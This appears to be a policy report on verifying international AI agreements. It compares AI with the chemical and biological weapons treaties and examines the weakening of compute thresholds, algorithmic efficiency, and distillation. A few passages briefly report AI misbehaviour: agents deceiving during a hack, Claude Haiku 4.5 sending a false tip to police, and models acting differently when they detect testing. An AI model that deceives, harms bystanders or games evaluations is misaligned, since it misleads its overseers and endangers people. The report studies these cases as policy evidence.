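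If the host refuses access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is happening there, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may not use secrecy to conceal a breach.

Managed access works in this example because the question is narrow. Sarin has a fixed structure and leaves traces, so inspectors can find out whether it was present without learning much else. But no state has publicly requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty took effect, so nobody knows whether managed access would satisfy a government with a serious suspicion. A state that requests one risks being wrong, revealing its intelligence sources or provoking a counter-accusation.

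### Why chemical companies helped

American chemical companies helped develop the managed access rules, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), a joint paper by drug industry representatives and independent scientists. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the industry a valuable partner in designing the monitoring for the Chemical Weapons Convention. From the late 1980s, governments and companies ran trial inspections at working plants so that negotiators could learn what an inspection would reveal before they settled the rules.

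The companies' main US association then lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty, and the Senate did so in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The companies did not sell chemical weapons, so the ban did not affect their products. But they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk.

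The United States made exceptions for itself under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate barred samples taken in the United States from going to foreign laboratories, and Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Any other member can cite these exceptions to justify its own.

### What the chemical inspectors caught

The OPCW's clearest success is with weapons that states admitted having. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. At commercial plants they have found mistakes in declarations, but there appears to be no public case of a routine visit uncovering weapons production. Companies may not have been making weapons, or the visits may have been too rare to catch any that were.

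Syria committed the best-documented breach of the treaty. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. OPCW inspectors then found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

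The members gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not, so in April 2021, four years after the attack, they suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Under the deterrence condition, detection was close to certain by then, but the treaty's penalty was small. Sampling had revealed that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but neither the inspectors nor the treaty's penalties had prevented the attack. Because a government committed the breach, the case is weak evidence about whether inspectors could catch a company.

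### The attempt to add inspections to the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not list specific agents or set quantity limits. A laboratory may keep a culture of anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to develop a weapon, so an inspector has to judge the purpose as well as identify the material.

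After signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. Western governments learned the programme's scale from a defector in 1989. Tucker (1998) wrote in *Strengthening the BWC* that the lack of monitoring had reduced the treaty to "a gentleman's agreement".

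Members began voluntary information exchanges in 1987 and had experts study verification from 1991. In 1995 a body called the Ad Hoc Group began to negotiate a binding protocol. The draft had three main elements:

- States would declare each year their most relevant dual-use facilities, meaning those that could serve either peaceful purposes or weapons.
- Members could request an investigation of a suspected breach.
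- Inspectors would also visit declared sites without any accusation, either to keep declarations honest or to clear up questions about them.

By 2001 the negotiating text was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages. The group's chairman, Tibor Toth, cut it to a compromise of 218 pages. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries spoke in favour of using his text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that his government could not support the text even with changes. He also declined to endorse further negotiations, Whitehair and Brugger reported at the time.

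### Company secrets, biodefence and detection

Mahley's statement, which appears in full in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), makes three distinct objections.

Mahley argued that in biotechnology, even a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal what makes it efficient. To protect these secrets, a company would have to hide so much that it might look suspicious, and competitors could exploit this by making false accusations.

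The United States also objected that the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention would affect biodefence, its work on protection against germ weapons. It had the largest such programme of any country in the talks. Detailed declarations would expose the programme's weak points, while exceptions could let a cheat hide banned work. Six weeks after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, the New York Times revealed several secret US projects. In one, a team had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts. The report showed what the government had to protect and how easily someone could assemble a small plant.

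The last objection was that inspectors would not find anything. The United States estimated that it alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. The key chemicals under the CWC are made in a limited number of recognisable plants because of their economics and toxicity, and failing to declare one of these plants is itself suspicious. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could work on biological weapons. Inspectors would see only a small fraction of the relevant facilities, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries and little interest in such weapons.

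If this last objection is right, it is enough on its own, because a visit that cannot detect anything is not worth even a small risk to secrets. It applies most strongly to random visits. Investigations of a specific suspicion would start from intelligence, so the number of laboratories in a country would matter much less. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the record of Mahley's testimony to Congress two weeks earlier, includes the opposing view of another witness, Leonard, who thought the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still improve American security.

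*U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of slides by Douglas Brown of the US Commerce Department, describes a US trial visit to a government-owned facility. Brown reports that the visitors picked up only limited proprietary information, but became more suspicious where their hosts denied access, even though the hosts offered alternatives. He also reports that it was almost impossible to show that no weapons work was happening, had happened or would happen there. No inspection can meet that standard, and the CWC does not apply it to chemical plants. The trial suggests that managed access can protect secrets in biology but is worse at removing doubt.

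### What the drug companies asked for

American drug companies supported some forms of verification. In their joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Klotz and colleagues record that the industry's association, PhRMA, supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected breaches. It opposed visits to sites where no one had alleged a breach, which FAS considered essential. In a letter that Brown quotes, the heads of PhRMA and the biotechnology and animal health associations called some of these visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger research and business.

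The industry feared losing biological samples as well as documents. According to a 1999 US law, a single bacterial strain can represent much of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. A badly handled 1994 visit to a Pfizer site, coordinated by the State Department, had already made companies warier.

PhRMA and FAS agreed that site managers, not the government, should decide what inspectors could see. This would have protected secrets but also let the inspected party limit the inspection, much as AI companies now do when they redact their evaluators' reports. The industry's demands helped weaken the draft, and officials then doubted that the weakened system would work. But the decision to reject the draft was the government's, and it also had its own reasons.

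The talks might have failed even without the American refusal. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted export control groups to dissolve once the protocol took effect, which the United States would never have accepted.

Some industry experts later thought the practical problems deserved more work. More than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers helped design trial inspections of drug and biotechnology plants, and CSIS published the plans in 2004. That was three years after the biological weapons protocol had collapsed, whereas chemical companies had tested inspections before the chemical weapons treaty was finished.

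### Talks about talks in 2026

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw a rare political opening but found no further action by December. Fluegel also reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme.

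AI could help compare the reports that states file, but it can't analyse what they withhold. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 74 of the 113 states that submitted voluntary reports restricted access to them. Software trained on the public reports would mostly scrutinise the countries that published them.

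A working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has met since states agreed to create it in 2022. By February 2026, its members broadly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). In August they still disagreed about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that five negotiating days were left. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists those days as 7–11 December. If the members succeed, states will have a mandate to discuss verification, for which they had a draft protocol 25 years ago.

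### Which treaty AI resembles

AI hardware resembles the chemical industry. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres need so much power and cooling that an undeclared one would be suspicious, as would an undeclared plant making nerve agent ingredients. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose inspecting chip factories, data centres and AI developers in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Frontier work is concentrated in the United States and China, so inspectors would also go where the risk is. Twenty visits a year would cover half of 40 large data centres, but only 0.2% of 10,000 laboratories.

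AI software resembles a biological agent in that a single copy is enough to make more. According to Brown's slides, an *E. coli* cell weighs a trillionth of a gram and has a doubling time of 15 minutes. With unlimited food, one cell would become a kilogram after 50 doublings, or twelve and a half hours. Limits on quantity therefore achieve little, because anyone who keeps one cell can regrow the rest. Similarly, anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model. A developer who modifies a small model for a dangerous purpose may use the same few chips as one who modifies it for medicine, and there could be thousands of both. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts to control germ weapons even considered restrictions on breweries, because their equipment is suitable for producing such weapons.

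The comparison with biology is too pessimistic in one respect. A microbe reproduces without much equipment, but a copied model needs chips to run, and running millions of copies takes a large data centre. Inspectors who could not find the copy might still notice if it were used on a large scale.

The comparison with chemistry is too optimistic in several ways. Sarin leaves traces in a reactor, but a training run leaves none in a chip once the operator clears its memory, so inspectors need records that start before the run. During a challenge inspection under the CWC, inspectors may search lorries leaving the site, but not departing staff or their private cars. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a departing employee could carry in a pocket.

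Chemical thresholds also last longer than compute thresholds. The amount of sarin that kills a person has not changed since 1997, whereas better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a dangerous model requires. States can also choose thresholds that favour themselves. Lewis writes that in conventional arms talks China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A compute limit could similarly favour whichever side needed less compute for the same result.

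Managed access would suit some AI rules better than others. An inspector could check that a data centre had stayed below a compute limit without learning how the company trains its models, and engineers are working on ways to do this confidentially. A rule about how far AI has sped up research would be harder to check this way, because the evidence is hard to separate from the company's secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment for this reason.

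AI companies also have more to lose than chemical and drug companies did. Those companies risked exposing their secrets, but neither treaty banned anything they wanted to sell. A limit on frontier AI would restrict AI companies' main product as well as open their sites to inspectors. Chemical companies supported ratification partly because they would have lost exports if their country had stayed out. AI companies would need a similar reason to support joining an agreement, such as the prospect of losing access to members' chips and customers if their government stayed out.

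## The 10^26 line: how cheaper training overtakes a fixed compute limit

Governments began writing compute thresholds into law in 2023, and the best-known is 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than that to train. A treaty with a fixed compute limit would also miss some capable models, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability requires.

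### Three legal lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 FLOP, a level no known model had reached. This threshold applied only until the department set its own. The threshold was much lower, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

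The European Union's AI Act chose a line ten times lower, and California's SB 53 returned to 10^26:

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | European Commission |
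| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information and incident reports | State legislature |

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Lawmakers wanted to cover models that could do serious harm, but nobody can test a model for that before it exists. They used training compute instead because a developer can calculate it in advance, and larger runs had generally produced more capable models. The line also limits coverage to rich companies. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes the companies above it as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which is about the right order of magnitude. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million.

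Some drafters expected the compute threshold to become outdated. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state agency set the threshold starting in 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general power to adjust which developers it covered. Lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes, according to another Assembly analysis.

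### What Anthropic disclosed

Leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of the models below this line had advanced the frontier.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He accepted that publishing the figure would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat, but thought the issue too important to keep secret.

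The disclosure means that a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 line. A company that has crossed the line once is therefore still a frontier developer, but most of the duties attach to individual models and don't apply to its models below the line.

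McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 line alone. If so, OpenAI never had to decide whether its agents' deception was serious enough to report, because the reporting requirement for deception covers only models above the line. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also found that SB 53 did not apply. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

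The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can estimate compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. Vladimir Nesov replied that he had estimated that some Claude Opus models were trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, but now thought several of them had probably stayed below 10^26.

Part of his difficulty was numerical precision, because chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. By Nesov's figures, halving the bits makes older Nvidia chips twice as fast and the newer Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. An inspector who knew only how many chips had run and for how long could misjudge the number of operations by the same factor.

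Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, including the Fable series, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure shows that a 10^26 limit misses some frontier models, but the limit may still cover the strongest ones.

### Three different kinds of "cheaper"

People who say AI is getting cheaper may mean that developers need fewer operations to train a model, that users pay less for an answer, or that chips perform each operation at lower cost. Only the number of training operations determines whether a training run is below a FLOP threshold.

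The most useful estimate for that purpose comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, and then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share a training method and differ in size, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

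exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply a fivefold and a fourfold fall, and the third implies a twentyfold fall. Across all three, the plausible range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. If Ho and colleagues instead follow the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rises to ninefold. An older study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, or close to threefold a year.

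A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gets a far higher figure by estimating how much less compute followers need to match an existing capability. One commenter objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure progress in the best algorithms, but the higher figure still matters to regulators. If the first model to show a dangerous ability was trained inefficiently, a limit based on its compute will be out of date almost at once.

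The price of using a model with a given level of capability has fallen faster than the compute needed to train one. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. Because this is the price of running a finished model, it also reflects smaller models, cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

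Individual cases vary widely around that average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with less than fiftyfold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of the annual fall, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

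Chips have improved much more slowly. Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If this compares exponential rates, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year. Epoch AI's earlier work found that the computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubled roughly every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Both figures are long-run averages, and a shortage can temporarily raise chip prices.

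Cheaper chips let more developers pay for a training run without changing how many operations it takes. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year and each operation becomes 1.5 times cheaper, the cost of training to that capability falls ninefold a year. A run that cost $140 million would cost about $16 million a year later and $190,000 after three years. Mistakenly applying the 13-fold price trend to training compute would make the compute requirement after three years appear ten times lower than the sixfold estimate implies.

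### How long a fixed line lasts

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year. After t years it takes 10^26 / r^t, and a hundredfold fall takes ln(100) / ln(r) years:

| Fall per year | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7×10^25 | 4.6×10^23 | 2.6 years |
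| Ninefold | 1.1×10^25 | 1.4×10^23 | 2.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10,000 H100s about 290 days now would take 100 H100s about 134 days three years later. Those chips fit into 13 standard servers, which many universities and medium-sized companies could house. A developer with a tenth of the chips has to wait only another 15 months to reach the same capability.

The 10^26 line is more than three years old. If the sixfold rate held throughout, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 now takes about 4×10^23. To keep covering that capability, a regulator would have had to lower the line about 250-fold.

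The sixfold estimate uses data up to 2025, and progress has probably accelerated since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Both larger training runs and better algorithms lower this measure, so its rate of decline can't simply replace the sixfold figure. McCandlish also expects AI systems to speed up research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, the compute requirement would fall 36-fold a year, and a hundredfold fall would take 1.3 years.

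Small actors may also benefit more slowly from better training methods. Ho and colleagues assume that these methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, the compute needed for a capability may fall quickly from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP but take much longer to reach 10^23. The later columns of the table would then overstate how quickly small groups could catch up.

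### Why the largest developers still need compute

The companies with the most chips can also use better algorithms. A developer that needs only a sixth of the compute for the same work may keep its compute budget unchanged and train a stronger model. Efficiency gains therefore help others match older frontier models, but those others may be no closer to the current frontier.

Growth in spending supports this argument. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each dollar also buys 1.5 times as much computation every year and algorithms become six times as efficient, a company that quadruples its spending gets 36 times as much effective compute. An actor with a fixed budget gets only nine times as much. On these assumptions, the gap between them widens fourfold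 every year.

Most of Anthropic's new models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan's disclosure, while the company was buying far more compute. At the rental price assumed earlier, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Companies also need chips for experiments, for failed or unreleased models, and for serving customers. The total compute needed to stay at the frontier can therefore remain very expensive even if a single training run does not, and existing laws count only the training run.

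Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Developers can build some of these models by copying much of a stronger model's ability instead of training from scratch. Ho and colleagues left copied models out of their calculation, so capabilities could spread faster than their estimate of training efficiency suggests.

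Whether this spread is dangerous depends on the capability and on how well others have prepared. An AI system that finds flaws in software does less damage once defenders have used a similar system to fix them. A system that helps design a pathogen may remain dangerous much longer, because vaccines and protective equipment take years to produce. A large lead for the most careful companies doesn't remove either danger, though it may give them better tools for defence.

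### What a compute limit can still do

A treaty could still use a compute limit to slow the leading developers. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, so a freeze on the size of training runs would have cut the pace of progress by a little under half. The estimate for algorithms alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the cut could be anywhere from about a tenth to four fifths.

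A treaty could also force developers to use smaller runs than they do now. On the same scale, cutting the largest run tenfold would lower capability by 0.39 units, about eight months of progress at the old pace. Better algorithms, which add 0.3 units a year, would make up for this one-time loss in about 15 months. Recovery might take longer if the treaty also left companies with less compute for the experiments they need to find better algorithms.

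A fixed compute limit cannot permanently prevent a capability if the compute needed to train it keeps falling. Suppose that states want to prevent a capability that would take 10^28 FLOP today, and ban all training runs above 10^26. A developer could reach that capability without breaking the treaty after 2.6 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, or after 4.2 years if it falls threefold.

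Such a delay may still be worth having if states know how they want to use it. A limit that held for 2.6 years would cover the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei wants, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. The treaty could delay the capability for longer by lowering its limit, but each reduction would bring smaller facilities under the rules, and inspectors would have more facilities to find.

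Participants in the LessWrong exchange make this point about a proposal called Plan A. As backslashN describes it, the plan would let developers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. One commenter concluded that publishing the algorithms makes secret projects easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic about the near term, guessing that Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and that new methods had since cut the requirement by a factor of three. If so, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, enough for a monitored limit to matter today.

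### Lowering the line

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic, which had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds.

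Lowering the line tenfold would offset about 15 months of falling compute requirements at the sixfold yearly rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate. To keep up with the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to lower the line by about 14% every month. California's recommendations are yearly, so its line could be almost six times too high by the next report, even if the legislature always acted at once. A treaty would be slower still if every signatory had to ratify each change, so it would need a schedule of reductions or a technical body with the power to make them.

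Lowering the line also brings in more models that pose no unusual danger. A line that kept pace with the capabilities of an October 2023 run of 10^26 FLOP would now be at 4 × 10^23 FLOP, only four times the level that European guidance uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It would apply to many developers who are far from the frontier. Inspecting all of them would be expensive, and the burden would give more companies a reason to oppose the agreement.

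### Testing capabilities

Regulators could instead use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide which models to restrict. Anthropic (2026) proposed such rules in its June policy framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, developers would test for four risks: help with biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems, and automated AI research. They would also publish summaries of the results.

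A test measures the danger directly, so a model that found thousands of serious software flaws would fail it whether training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. The EU AI Act already partly allows for this, because the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. A developer above the line can also argue that its model is not a systemic risk.

However, a developer can only run the full set of tests once the model exists, and by then staff could copy it or use it in secret. Unlike limits on training, tests cannot prevent a dangerous model from being built, only its release or wider use. They also require the developer's cooperation, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Above all, inspectors cannot test a model they do not know about. More efficient training could increase the number of such models, and a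 treaty would still have to track chips to find their developers.

### Regulating by company size

A third option is to regulate companies and cover everything they build. Revenue and research budgets do not shrink when algorithms improve, so a rule based on them would still apply to the leading companies when their training runs got smaller. It would also have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, the inexpensive model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

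Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, with periodic review. The June framework uses both developer size and compute. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, the framework's testing duty applies to models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers have at least $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on AI research.

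How a law combines its compute and revenue thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that exceed both, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a very rich company can fall outside them by training efficiently. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover every model from a large company and any very large training run by a small one. That would include some harmless products, but lawmakers could limit the burden by requiring less information about weaker models.

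Company size is a better test in domestic law than in a treaty. A spending cutoff would catch a well-funded start-up with no customers, which a revenue cutoff would miss, but both could miss a military laboratory, which has no revenue and may have a secret budget. A small group that used a hundred chips to reproduce an older dangerous model would fall below every cutoff. A size test can therefore keep the leading companies under supervision as training gets cheaper, but it does nothing to stop others from reproducing the models those companies have already built.

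## Distillation and open weights: capable models without a large training run

A developer can match much of what an existing model does without repeating its training. The developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or download and modify an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy. Both methods take so little computing that a limit on large training runs would not cover either.

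### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it, usually a smaller one, is the student.

1. The developer collects questions and sends them to the teacher.
2. The developer saves the teacher's answers, along with its written reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. The student trains on the saved text. At each word, the computer adjusts the student's parameters so that the word the teacher wrote becomes more likely.

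AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

Training a student model takes relatively little compute because the teacher model has already searched for good solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek taught its R1 model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage in which the model wrote 16 attempts at every question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. A student trained on R1's finished solutions skips the failed attempts. It also starts from a base model that has already been pretrained, so the last step can be very small even though the whole process took a lot of compute.

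### Two experiments from January 2025

DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples produced with R1 to train six smaller open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per sample, training the 32-billion-parameter model with three passes over the data took about 2×10^21 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could do in 16 hours.

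In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the least data that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions, collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers, and kept 1,000 examples that were hard, varied and well formatted. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on those examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 H100-hours, which costs about $14 at $2 per H100-hour.

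The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond tests PhD-level science.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before tuning | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
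| 32B student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Far more than 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | Not public | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 took 394 H100-hours and was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000, while 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results on AIME than the chosen set. Only about 54% of the teacher's answers in the chosen set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model's pretraining data already contained a lot of reasoning, and that training on the 1,000 examples merely activated an ability the model already had.

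That explanation also limits what the experiment proves, because a thousand examples would have taught the student very little without the base model. Alibaba pretrained that model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The final tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/350,000 as much.

The tests were narrow too. AIME has only 30 problems, so the jump from 26.7% to 56.7% means nine more correct answers, and two of those came from making the model reason for longer before answering. On the science questions, both students scored well below R1 and o1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used even R1 for economically valuable work.

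### How far behind open models are now

Cloutier and colleagues think this has changed. They judge that two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model trails closed models, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gaps are probably longer.

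Other measures show similar or larger gaps between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. In cybersecurity, a more worrying field for a treaty, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model matches what closed models could do half a year earlier.

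It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

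The leading open models are large. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by up to a year. If that lag has held, they can now do roughly what frontier models could do in late 2025.

### What the American companies allege

In February 2026, three American companies reported large-scale copying of their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts against Gemini. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

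The numbers then grew. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, cites a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged |
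|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

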